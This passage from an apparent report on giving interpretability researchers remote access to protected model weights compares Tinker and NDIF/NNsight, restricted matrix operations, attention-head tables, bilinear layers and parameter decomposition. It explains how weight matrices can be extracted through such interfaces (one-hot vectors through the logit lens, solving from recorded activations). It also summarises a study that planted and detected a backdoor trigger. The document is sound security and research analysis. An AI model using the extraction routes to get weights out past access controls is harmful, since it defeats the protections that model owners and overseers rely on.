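According to Shlegeris, such an interface would cover most work on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and studies of how training affects a model's personality. Some other projects need closer access to weights, but not to those of a dangerous model. Engineers who make models run faster can usually work on an early, less capable snapshot, and people who study the first stage of training mostly experiment on small models. He was less sure about quantisation, which saves memory by storing weights less precisely, because researchers might have to test it on the final model. The main remaining category was research on model internals, including interpretability.

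The post gives no reasons for that exception. Tinker returns a model's outputs but not its activations, so researchers can't use it to record residual stream vectors. The exception may mean only that interpretability research needs a richer service than Tinker, or it may mean that the research needs the raw weights. Most commenters who discussed this favoured the first reading.

### Recording and adding residual stream vectors

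One commenter proposed a version of Tinker that would also let users work with activations, but expected it to be complicated and perhaps to cover only a small part of interpretability. Another thought researchers could do a significant majority of interpretability work on frontier models if they could record residual stream vectors and add to them, even at a single layer. The reason, according to a further comment, was that the field had moved away from intricate experiments that copy attention patterns from one prompt to another, and researchers now worked almost entirely with the residual stream.

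Those two operations are enough for many interpretability experiments. For example, to test whether a chat model stores a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn, a researcher could record the vector at that marker for a request about cooking and for one about tax. The researcher could then subtract the cooking vector from the tax vector and add the difference at the marker while the model processes the cooking request. If the model starts talking about tax, the marker probably does carry the summary. With recordings alone, the researcher could train a probe, a simple formula that predicts from a vector whether, for instance, the model is about to refuse. Recordings can also be used to train sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to break each vector into a few recognisable features.

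The same two operations would be much less useful to the researcher studying the head that completes split words. The stream after the first layer might show that the model expects "alph" after a bare "R", but every head in that layer adds to the same vector, so the researcher would need each head's output separately to find out which one was responsible. Finding out which other words that head links would require either a large number of test texts or the weights.

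Nobody in the exchange counted papers, so the claim about where the field has moved is an informed impression. Bucknall and Trager's count, which put activations only slightly ahead of weights, dates from 2023 and doesn't settle the question. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers but recorded which models they studied, not which operations they used. How often researchers use a method is also an imperfect guide to how much they need it. They may use the residual stream so much partly because it is easy to record in a large model, in which case they would use other methods more if those became as easy.

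The commenters also raised objections to the proposal, starting with speed. If a researcher changes activations with a custom function that runs on their own computer, the server has to stop partway through the model, send the vectors out and wait for them to come back. Suppose 32 prompts of 15 tokens each go through Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions. One layer's vectors fill about 4 megabytes. At 60 megabytes a second, the round trip takes about 0.13 seconds, and doing it at all 32 layers takes over four seconds, with the GPU mostly idle. Recording activations has a similar problem, because a large model's vectors for a million tokens can fill 20 gigabytes.

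Both problems disappear if the researcher's function runs next to the model. The server could train the probe and return only the finished formula, which takes up 20 kilobytes for a stream of 10,000 dimensions. But the server would then have to accept more complicated instructions than Tinker does, and each additional kind of instruction gives an attacker something else to try. One commenter worried that several added operations might interact in ways that broke the security rules. Another thought user-supplied functions could work, since researchers need only a few simple operations on activations, but conceded that the attack surface would be far larger than if the server ran no user code.

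### How NNsight runs an experiment on a remote model

Some commenters pointed to a system that already works this way. NNsight is a free Python library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a publicly funded American service that runs NNsight experiments on large open-weight models. It runs the researcher's calculation on the same machines as the model.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the 2024 design with an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model the words "The truth is the" and forced three neurons in one feed-forward block to a high value, which made it reverse its meaning and produce a word such as "lie" where it would have produced "truth". The experiment goes through these steps:

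1. The researcher writes a few lines of Python in a notebook. They name the model and the prompt, set the three neurons to 10, and mark the model's output with the command `.save()`.
2. NNsight doesn't run these lines yet. It records them as an intervention graph, a diagram of every operation and the values that flow between them. Some links carry values from the model into the researcher's calculation, and others carry results back into the model.
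3. The library can check on the researcher's own computer that the matrices and vectors have compatible shapes. A valid graph also can't contain a loop. A researcher can't, for example, use the output of layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 5 has already finished.
4. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. If the model is too big for one GPU, each GPU holds a slice of the weights and receives the whole graph.
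5. The server runs the model on the prompt. When it reaches the three neurons, it carries out the researcher's change and continues with the altered values.
6. The server returns the values that the researcher marked. Everything else stays behind.

In the notebook, this looks almost the same as working on a local model. The researcher adds `remote=True` to one line, waits, and plots the result.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured the wait by timing activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, on 32 prompts. On their own machine, NNsight took about six seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B and a third of a second to patch. Three other popular libraries patched at about the same speed. They then compared local runs with NDIF on models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Local loading time grew nearly in proportion to model size, while NDIF needed almost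 no loading time because it keeps its models ready. Communication with NDIF added roughly the same delay to patching for every model. Overall, NDIF saved time on models with 3 billion parameters or more.

The team also tested Petals, an older system that sends activations back to the user's computer for each change. Petals and NDIF were about equally fast when researchers only ran the model, but NDIF was significantly faster when they changed the model's activations. This supports the commenter who worried about round trips, but also shows that a service can avoid them.

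These timings make NDIF look like a slightly better substitute for a notebook than it is. A notebook user loads the model once and keeps it loaded, so NDIF saves loading time only on the first question of a session and adds a communication delay to every later one. Users may also have to wait when the shared service is busy. But even a two-minute wait is a minor inconvenience for a researcher, and patching 32 prompts takes far less time than that.

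NDIF has grown into a regular research service. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes it as free to researchers and students with an American affiliation or collaborator, and running on the Delta computing cluster at the University of Illinois. A task may last only a fraction of a second, and many users share each loaded model. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds that users can have other models loaded on demand, including snapshots from partway through training. The largest model shown, Llama-3.1-405B, has 405 billion parameters. People who don't want to write code can use a website called Workbench.

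### Whether NDIF users can read the weights

Every model on NDIF is open-weight, so its users could download the weights themselves. NDIF saves them the cost of the hardware and has little reason to hide the weights.

NDIF almost certainly doesn't hide model weights from its users. On the project's web page, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list model parameters, along with activations and gradients, among what NNsight gives access to. Their paper explains that NDIF users work with a copy of the shared parameters rather than with the originals directly. This stops one user's changes from interfering with another's experiment, but users can still read the weights from the copy.

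The introductory documentation for NDIF's *nnsight* contains no example of fetching a weight matrix from the remote service, but it does include an analysis, the logit lens, that would be enough to get one. A researcher multiplies the residual stream from a middle layer by the model's final matrix to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. The matrix stays on the server and only the predicted word comes back. But the researcher could replace the residual stream with any vector and save the whole result. A vector with a one in the first position and zeros elsewhere returns the first column of the matrix. If the stream has 768 dimensions, 768 such vectors recover the whole matrix, which is the same identity-matrix method as before, applied one column at a time.

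NNsight has also become more permissive. The commenter who thought user-supplied functions could be workable had talked to NNsight's engineers, who saw little risk of malicious code because the server accepted only simple operations arranged in a graph. That describes the 2024 design. In June 2025, four months before the exchange, NDIF (2025) announced a preliminary release of NNsight 0.5 with the "ability to run any code" inside an experiment. According to the documentation for version 0.6.2, the library captures the user's code and runs it directly in a separate thread, which waits for the model to produce each value. By November 2026, with version 0.8.4, users were writing ordinary Python. The server may impose limits, but the introductory documentation for these versions doesn't describe any. An interface that accepts any code is close to Anthropic's Garçon and gives a security team much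 less to rely on than the 2024 design did.

The older design would suit a protected model better. The defences that Thiergart and colleagues suggest against composition attacks depend on knowing the order of operations in advance, and an intervention graph lists every operation in a fixed order. A server could automatically inspect the whole graph, reject it if it contained a forbidden path from a weight matrix to a saved value, and still answer within seconds. It would also have to keep a running total, because a user could spread a theft over thousands of graphs that each look harmless.

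Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues believe it is technically feasible for companies to adopt their system while keeping model parameters secret, and they encourage companies to try it. They haven't demonstrated this, though. NDIF shows that researchers can work interactively with the internals of a very large model on someone else's computer. But it has never needed the restrictions that would keep the parameters out of researchers' reach, so whether they could still work this way under those restrictions is untested.

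### Adding a few matrix operations

Suppose a company built the restricted version, which let researchers run texts and record or change activations at any point, but not save a weight matrix. To let them also study weights, the company could add operations that do the multiplication on the server and return a short answer. The following operations would be fairly easy to offer. The sizes assume two bytes per score and a model with 6,400 heads, each 128 wide.

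| What the researcher wants to know | What the server does | Size of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which words does a direction in the residual stream favour? | Multiplies the vector by the final matrix and keeps the top hundred tokens | Under 1 kilobyte |
| Which words does a head link? | Builds the table of word links and keeps the thousand strongest | About 10 kilobytes |
| Which later heads pick up what this head writes? | Multiplies the matrices of each pair of heads and returns one score per pair | Up to 13 kilobytes |
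| How many independent directions does a head use when it copies information? | Calculates the strength of each direction in the OV circuit | 256 bytes |

With these four operations, the researcher in the opening example could search any head for links between word halves and check that head's place names a few seconds later. The service could answer without returning a row or column of any matrix. A user can still learn something about the weights from each answer, so unlimited answers would be a risk, but the service can count and limit them.

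Such operations don't fit neatly into the categories that companies and outside testers use to discuss access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops with AI companies, testers and security specialists. It defines grey-box access as a limited view of internals such as activations, and white-box access as full access to the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. A list of a head's thousand strongest links is calculated from the weights but reveals very little of them. A company that treated everything calculated from weights as white-box would forbid this list while allowing users to record activations that might reveal more.

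Recording activations can replace a good deal of weight analysis. In a first-layer head, the attention score between two tokens depends on a query vector for one and a key vector for the other, and each vector depends only on its own token, apart from adjustments for position. A researcher could run all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary through the model, record the head's query and key for each, and multiply them locally to get the score for every pair. The recordings would take up about 26 megabytes. For a head in a deeper layer, the researcher could replace the residual stream just before that layer with each token's starting vector, then record the query and key. An interface that can replace and record activations inside a head therefore already supports this analysis, with no special operation for weights.

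Recording the vectors that enter a head and the queries it produces also reveals the head's matrices. Anyone with both can solve for the query matrix as an ordinary set of equations, and 50,000 tokens supply more than enough of them. The crude version of the interface, which only records and adds to the residual stream at one layer, doesn't allow this direct calculation, but it can't produce the table of word links either. A special operation that returns only the strongest links is more useful than the crude interface and reveals less than the recordings, so there is a good case for building such operations instead of giving access to more activations.

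Some research would remain impossible through a remote interface, whatever operations the company added. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* rewrites weights in a way the researchers had to invent for that particular model, so no security team could have offered the operation beforehand. The same problem arises when someone wants to scan a raw matrix for odd patterns without knowing what they might look like. The server could return a summary of the matrix only after someone had decided what to summarise.

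Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into simpler components that add up to the original, so a researcher who received all the components could reconstruct the model. The service could run the decomposition itself and show a few components at a time if the method were stable. But while researchers are still developing the method, they constantly change the algorithm, and each change is new code that runs on all the weights.

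For these cases, a company could combine the interface with reviewed batch jobs. If the interface could answer nine of ten dependent questions within minutes and one needed new code with a two-day review, the series would take a little over two working days instead of 20. Shlegeris similarly thinks that even if a tenth of a company's researchers still needed direct access to the weights, moving everyone else to an interface would be a big improvement. But that tenth would include many interpretability researchers, and someone inventing a new way to read weights may need new code for nearly every question, so a series of ten would still take close to 20 days.

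## Reading attention heads and bilinear layers from their weights

How often a question needs new code depends on the calculation. Two calculations come up most often as reasons for reading weights directly. One builds tables for attention heads, such as the table of word links in the opening example. The other finds what a bilinear layer responds to. A bilinear layer is a simplified feed-forward block whose behaviour a researcher can work out exactly from its weights.

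### The two tables of an attention head

Elhage and colleagues write the score that a head gives to an earlier token as

xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

where xᵢ is the residual stream vector of the current token, xⱼ is the vector of the earlier token, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. The raised T means that rows and columns change places. W_Q shortens the current token's vector to a query, W_K shortens the earlier token's vector to a key, and the score is the sum of their entries multiplied in pairs. Most models also divide it by a constant.

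In the first layer, these vectors come straight from the token embedding W_E, which has one column for each token. Putting the whole embedding in place of each vector gives the scores for every pair of tokens at once. This is the table of word links, or QK table:

W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

A companion table, the OV table, gives the effect of copying from each token on the model's prediction:

W_U W_O W_V W_E

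Read from right to left, this formula looks up a token, extracts what the head copies from it (W_V), writes that to the residual stream (W_O), and converts the result into a score for every possible next token (W_U, the unembedding).

For an example small enough to do by hand, take a vocabulary of three tokens: the whole word "Ralph", a bare "R", and "alph". Give each token a dimension of its own, so that "Ralph" is (1, 0, 0), "R" is (0, 1, 0) and "alph" is (0, 0, 1). The embedding and unembedding then change nothing. Suppose the head works in a single dimension and has these weights:

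- W_Q = (0, 2, 0), so "R" has a query of 2 and the other tokens have 0.
- W_K = (3, 0, 1), so the keys are 3 for "Ralph", 0 for "R" and 1 for "alph".
- W_V = (1, 0, 0), so the head copies something only from "Ralph".
- W_O = (0, 0, 4), written as a column, so whatever the head copies raises the score of "alph".

Multiplying each query by each key gives the QK table:

| Current token | Earlier "Ralph" | Earlier "R" | Earlier "alph" |
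|---|---|---|---|
| "Ralph" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "R" | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| "alph" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the text is "Ralph" followed by "R". At "R", the head gives "Ralph" an attention score of 6 and "R" itself a score of 0. To turn these scores into proportions, the model raises e (about 2.718) to each score and divides by the total. "Ralph" gets 403.4 out of 404.4, or 99.75 percent. The only nonzero entry in the OV table is a 4 that links "Ralph" to "alph", so the head adds 0.9975 × 4, or 3.99, to the score of "alph". This multiplies the probability of "alph" relative to each of the other two tokens by about 54.

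The tables can also explain some of a model's mistakes. A head stores its attention scores in one table and the effects of copying in the other, so it can't treat every combination of three words separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They often saw such errors in the tables of one-layer models.

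### A test for copying

Many heads are copying heads, which make a token more likely to appear again after it has appeared once. Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the OV table to find these heads without reading billions of entries. An eigenvector of the table is a combination of tokens that the table only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue means that a group of tokens, such as plural words, raises its own scores. A random table has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is probably copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, which matched what the researchers saw in the tables.

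The test takes little compute because swapping the two factors of a matrix product does not change its non-zero eigenvalues. A computer can therefore work with a 64 × 64 matrix instead of one with 50,000 rows and columns. In the three-token example, swapping the factors reduces the calculation to W_V times W_O, which is 1×0 + 0×0 + 0×4 = 0. If W_O were (4, 0, 0), so that "Ralph" made "Ralph" more likely, the result would be 4.

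The zero shows a weakness of the test. The split-word head helps the model repeat a name, but the test misses this because the head links one token to a different one. Elhage and colleagues also saw heads in slightly larger models that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense, which helped the models choose pronouns and verb endings. They warn that a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' scores, and they regard the test as strong evidence of copying but not proof.

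### Scores for pairs of heads

A head in a later layer may depend on what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream. The composition score measures how strongly the weights connect the two. For the later head's keys, it is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)

Here W_QK is W_Qᵀ W_K for the later head, and W_OV is W_O W_V for the earlier one. The double bars stand for the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Similar formulas cover the later head's queries and the information it copies.

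For heads that work in one dimension, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction the earlier head writes and the direction the later head reads. The split-word head writes along (0, 0, 4), so its composition score with a later head whose key matrix is (0, 3, 4) would be 16 / (4 × 5), or 0.8. The score would be zero if the later head's key matrix were (1, 0, 0).

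Elhage and colleagues calculated the scores for every pair of heads in a two-layer model. The high scores were between a first-layer head that mostly attends to the previous token and several second-layer heads. The second-layer heads turned out to be induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. The first-layer head makes this possible by recording at each position which token came before it.

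The published diagram of these scores contained an error because the team's software swapped factors as a shortcut, which works for eigenvalues but not for norms. For the split-word head, W_O W_V has a norm of 4, while W_V W_O is zero. The corrected diagram kept the main connection but added others, including connections to a second first-layer head that two of the induction heads relied on. Anyone who had tried the software on a pair of small matrices could have caught the mistake, so the testing that the SL5 draft requires would have helped.

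Composition scores work less well in larger models. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports that pairs of heads already known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. The difference became much clearer after the researchers split each head's matrices into simpler components and scored them separately.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, trace part of the problem to scale, because a few directions with large weights can dominate the composition score even if the two heads otherwise have little in common. Their alternative, the projection kernel, measures how much the directions that one head writes overlap with those that the other reads, and ignores how strongly either head uses them. They compared the two measures on the 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers of GPT-2 small, an open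 model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Over all pairs, the rankings agreed well, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 percent by either measure, which are the ones a researcher would want to examine, the correlations were only between −0.25 and 0.19.

The projection kernel did better at connecting heads that earlier researchers had linked to the same task. That is a good reason to prefer it, but those researchers found the links by running the model on example sentences, so the check depended on experiments with activations.

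### What a bilinear layer responds to

An ordinary feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to its intermediate results, which makes it hard to trace an output back to the input. A bilinear layer omits this function. It multiplies the input x by two matrices, W and V, and multiplies the results entry by entry, giving (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) use the absence of the nonlinear function to represent each output as a matrix that they can decompose.

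Suppose the input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and one output uses the rows w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1). The output is

(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

The same calculation in matrix form starts with w vᵀ, whose rows are both (1, −1). Its two off-diagonal entries contribute −x₁x₂ and +x₁x₂, which cancel. Averaging the matrix with its transpose removes them and leaves a symmetric matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). Its eigenvectors lie along the two axes, with eigenvalues of 1 and −1. The output therefore rises with the size of x₁ and falls with the size of x₂, whatever their signs. For example, the inputs (3, 1) and (−3, 1) both give 8. Neither w nor v lies along an axis, so a researcher who looked only at w and v could easily miss this rule.

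A real layer has many outputs, and researchers usually care about some combination of them, such as the direction that raises the score of one word. They add up the symmetric matrices in the right proportions to get a single matrix for that direction. If its eigenvectors are e₁, e₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the layer's output in that direction is exactly

λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

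If most eigenvalues are close to zero, a few eigenvectors describe nearly everything that affects the output.

Pearce and colleagues first tried this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Only a small fraction of each digit's 512 eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal stroke at the top and the next two matched the bottom of the digit. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 percent. When the team retrained the network from a new starting point, the top eigenvectors had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. Some networks had eigenvectors that depended on stray pixels near the edge of the image. The team used these to design, without running the network, patterns that made it misread digits.

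They also took up a public challenge to find the secret rule an image classifier had learned. The rule was to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training images and a hint. In a bilinear version of the classifier, one eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector showed the target picture. The method didn't work on the original classifier, which wasn't bilinear.

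The language results are less clear-cut. Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer model with 33 million parameters on children's stories and found a circuit in it that handles phrases such as "not good". One internal feature becomes active after words such as "not" and makes positive words more likely when the context is negative. Its matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Predictions from the two corresponding eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activity, and 0.76 when the activity was high. They say they picked this example because it was clear. In larger models with 162 and 335 million parameters, predictions from two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the activity of most features, counting only when the feature was active.

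The team chose the output directions by training sparse autoencoders on recorded activations, so this analysis used more than weights. The results depended heavily on that training. Running it 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's own error hardly changed. For the last layer, researchers can use vocabulary words as directions instead. If they have no directions, they can use a standard matrix method to find the strongest ones. In a digit-recognition network, the strongest direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a horizontal one.

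### Whether anyone will build bilinear models

Companies could make their models easier to read by adopting bilinear layers, and the loss in performance seems small. Pearce and colleagues compared these layers with SwiGLU, a feed-forward block common in current models. After training on the same amount of data, the bilinear model had a prediction error of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321. After the same training time, the errors were 1.337 and 1.336. The blog post *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes 500-million-parameter models that also use bilinear attention. They needed about 4 percent more data to match standard models, though the post gives a range for the true difference of 15 percent worse to 10 percent better.

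Nobody has published such a comparison at the size of a leading model, and companies have little reason to accept even a small loss. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed models still use gated layers with a curved function, and that getting a bilinear layer means training a model from scratch. Pearce and colleagues partly avoided this by taking TinyLlama, an open model of 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually removing the curve during 400 million tokens of further training. Its error ended up about 0.05 higher than in a copy that kept the curve. A company could convert its own model this way, but anyone auditing the converted copy would be examining a different model from the original.

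Other researchers have tried to widen the method. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes an activation function meant to match SwiGLU's performance while keeping the eigenvectors readable. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) extends the decomposition to several layers at once, but only in small models, and predicts that interactions in deeper models will be harder to interpret.

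The most useful extension for security work may be a way to compare two models. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) derived a formula that gives 1 only if two bilinear models compute the same function, apart from an overall positive scale. They tested it on a network that reads house numbers. Partway through training, they taught the network to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. This backdoor worked 96 percent of the time and didn't show up in accuracy on normal images. They then measured how sharply different comparisons separated the versions before and after the change. Comparing outputs on normal images gave 0.09, while the formula gave 0.24, or 0.43 when applied only to the weights behind the answer "9". Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but a defender would already have to know about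 the diamond. Once both versions are available, the formula needs no decisions from a researcher, so it would suit a reviewed batch job well. It doesn't apply to most current models because they aren't bilinear.

### What makes current models harder to read

SwiGLU differs from a bilinear layer only in passing one of the two factors through a curve that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. In the example with w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), a bilinear layer gives 8 for both the input (3, 1) and its opposite, (−3, −1). With the curve applied to the first factor, the outputs are about 7.9 and 0.14. No symmetric matrix can produce this, because the matrix formula always gives the same output for an input and its opposite. The exact eigenvector method therefore fails for SwiGLU layers, which make up a large share of the model. Elhage and colleagues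 put feed-forward blocks at two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads depend on those blocks too.

Since 2021, many models have also adopted rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) before rotation, and the angle grows by one radian per token. Their score is 0.54 when the tokens are next to each other and −0.99 when they are three apart. A single QK table can't show this effect of distance, so the researcher has to build one for each distance of interest, but the OV table stays the same.

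Many models also save memory by having several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google, has four query heads in each layer and one set of keys and values for all of them. If a researcher uses the projection kernel to measure which later heads read their keys from a given earlier head, all four heads in a later layer get exactly the same score, so their scores count as one finding rather than four.

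Normalization also makes the scores in the table less reliable. The model rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before each layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues could fold most of this operation into the neighbouring weights, but not the scaling factor, which depends on the text. A link with a score of 6 in the table may have a score of 3 in one sentence and 8 in another. Links in different layers are also hard to compare because each layer has its own factor.

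The last difficulty is that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Suppose the three-token model had only two dimensions, with "Ralph" at (1, 0), "R" at (0, 1) and "alph" at (1, 1). A head with W_Q = (0, 2) and W_K = (3, 0) would link "R" to "Ralph" with a score of 6, as before. It would also link "R" to "alph" with the same score, because "alph" shares a dimension with "Ralph". Accidental links like this are common in a large model, and a researcher can't tell from the table alone which links matter in real text.

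*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by combining weights with a short run of the model. Its method, WeightLens, works on transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block using a small number of active features. For each feature, WeightLens finds the tokens and earlier features with unusually strong connections in the weights. It then runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that activate the feature. For features that respond to particular words, its descriptions were at least as good as those of existing methods. Features that depend on context have no such list, so the team used a different method, based on activations, for these. WeightLens follows the same steps and cut-offs for every feature, so a researcher could submit the whole procedure as one program.

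### Which steps a researcher could list in advance

A researcher can list a step in advance if the program can specify what to calculate and save before anyone sees a result. Much of the work on heads and bilinear layers meets this condition, but most of it leaves something for a person to decide afterwards.

| Analysis | What a program can do unattended | What someone has to decide afterwards |
|---|---|---|
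| QK and OV tables | Build both tables for every head and save the strongest entries | Whether the entries form a meaningful pattern |
| Copying test | Calculate the eigenvalues for every head | Which heads deserve a closer look |
| Scores for pairs of heads | Score every pair in different layers | Which measure to trust and which pairs to follow up |
| Eigenvectors of a bilinear layer | Find the strongest ones for every word or feature | What each one represents, and whether the features were good enough |

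The tables for single heads are the easiest case. A model with 10,000 heads has 20,000 tables. At one second per table, one chip would build them all in under six hours. Storing the thousand strongest entries of each table would take about 200 megabytes in total.

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) did a similar analysis on the OV tables of every head in six open models, the largest of which, Llama-3.1 70B, has 5,120 heads. They listed 20 relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense, and collected example pairs for each. A program then checked how often each head's table ranked the right answer near the top. They counted a head as carrying out a relation if its table did this for at least 15 percent of the pairs.

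They then ran the models to check the tables, including those for heads in deeper layers. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between a head's table and its real output was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but only about 0.45 for linking companies to products. Switching off the heads identified from the tables for capitals cut accuracy on questions about capitals from 97 percent to zero, while switching off random heads left it at 95 percent. Reading weights by a fixed recipe can therefore find heads that matter to the model's output, at least for relations that someone has listed in advance.

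For relations that nobody had listed, the program picked out the tokens that each head amplified most, and GPT-4o described what the head did to them. This gave descriptions for 62 percent of the heads in two of the models, including a head that extended periods of time, from day to month and month to year. In GPT-2 XL, the entries that the program chose this way had almost no overlap with the highest-scoring entries, so a batch job that saved only the highest scores would have discarded most of this evidence.

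If the 10,000 heads are spread over 100 layers, there are about 50 million pairs of heads in different layers. A computer could probably score them all within an hour, and the three scores for each pair would fit into 300 megabytes. But the top 3 percent would still be 1.5 million pairs, and different measures put different pairs in that group. There are about 160 billion chains of three heads, and storing a single score for each would take more than 300 gigabytes. Someone has to choose which pairs and chains to study, and that choice usually depends on what has already been found.

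The discovery of induction heads shows how such choices follow one another. Elhage and colleagues began with the composition scores, which led them to a few heads. Looking at where those heads attended in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, they noticed that the heads often picked the token after an earlier copy of the current one. To test this, they ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads behaved as expected. Finally, they multiplied the matrices of the two connected heads and used eigenvalues to check that the combined table matched identical tokens.

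None of the later steps was predictable at the start, but only the final check, which was a new calculation, needed new code. An approved script that records attention could have been run on both the novel and the random tokens by changing only the text. If new code takes two working days to approve and a rerun takes an hour, as in the earlier example, the whole series would have taken a little over four days, whereas it could have taken an afternoon in a notebook.

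Once a method is published, its computations are also easier to list in advance. Elhage and colleagues had to work out the check for induction heads, but a researcher today can include it in the first script. Someone applying established methods to a new model could therefore do most of the work in a few reviewed jobs, unless the methods fail on that model. *Talking Heads* started from a published formula but got noise, and had to devise a better one.

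An AI model could make some of the choices instead of a person. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models and a Python session that stayed open but had no network access. Nobody told Claude which method to use, and it couldn't run the models. In all 15 attempts, its answer included the copying head that Kundu had identified by measurement. It did much worse at naming the training data, answering "English" every time, although the three models had learned from Python code, Japanese in Roman letters and English. A company could run such a session inside the weight enclave and let only a short report out, which would remove the wait for a human to choose the next step. But Claude wrote new code as it went, and the SL5 draft would require somebody to test and sign that code before it ran.

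## Newer methods that break the weights into simpler parts

A table of word links for one attention head takes about a second to build, but overlapping features fill it with accidental links. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to avoid this problem with a long automated computation that finds simpler parts within a model's weights. Others train models whose weights are simpler to begin with. The long computation needs the raw weights but can run unattended as a batch job. Whether the researcher still needs the weights afterwards depends on the method.

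### What parameter decomposition looks for

In most versions of parameter decomposition, the components that add up to the weights are pieces of single matrices. Each one reads from a single direction and writes to a single direction. Take the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (2, 3). It is the sum of two components:

- Component A reads the first input number and writes (2, 2) times that number.
- Component B reads the second input number and writes (0, 3) times that number.

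For the input (5, 0), the matrix gives (10, 10). Component A produces all of it, so a researcher explaining this input can ignore B. Splitting the matrix by rows would also give two components, but it would take both to produce (10, 10).

A large matrix has endless possible splits, so a computer has to search for a good one. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four conditions for the search:

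- The components add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible matter for any one input.
- The components that don't matter for an input can be removed, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Requiring that the irrelevant components be removable in any combination rules out a trivial solution. Without this requirement, the method could create a separate component for every training text, make each one reproduce the model's output on its own text, and mark all the others as irrelevant there. That would be a lookup table, which explains nothing about the model. It fails the requirement because removing only some of the irrelevant components would leave others that interfere with the output.

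### From toy models to a small language model

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. Each of its components could be as large as the whole model, so 100 components took up 100 times the model's memory. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) judged it impractical because it took a lot of compute and was very sensitive to its settings. Their replacement used the smaller components described above and tested them by removing random amounts of the ones that didn't seem to matter. They worked mainly with toy models, though other researchers later applied the method to one layer of GPT-2 small.

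In May 2026, Braun and Sharkey's team decomposed a complete language model, apart from its embedding table. It had four layers and 67 million parameters, and the team had trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), repeats the following steps:

1. The computer runs the original model on 64 passages of 512 tokens and keeps its predictions.
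2. A second neural network reads the model's activations and scores every component for every token. A score of 1 means that the component has to stay, and 0 means that it can go.
3. The computer weakens the low-scoring components by random amounts and runs the model again. It also searches for the amounts that would do the most damage to the predictions, and runs the model with those.
4. It measures how far the new predictions differ from the original ones.
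5. It adjusts the components and the scoring network to make these differences smaller and the scores lower. An extra penalty discourages components that matter for many different tokens, since these often combine unrelated jobs.

A leftover matrix holds whatever the components miss, so the total is always exact, and the training keeps this leftover small.

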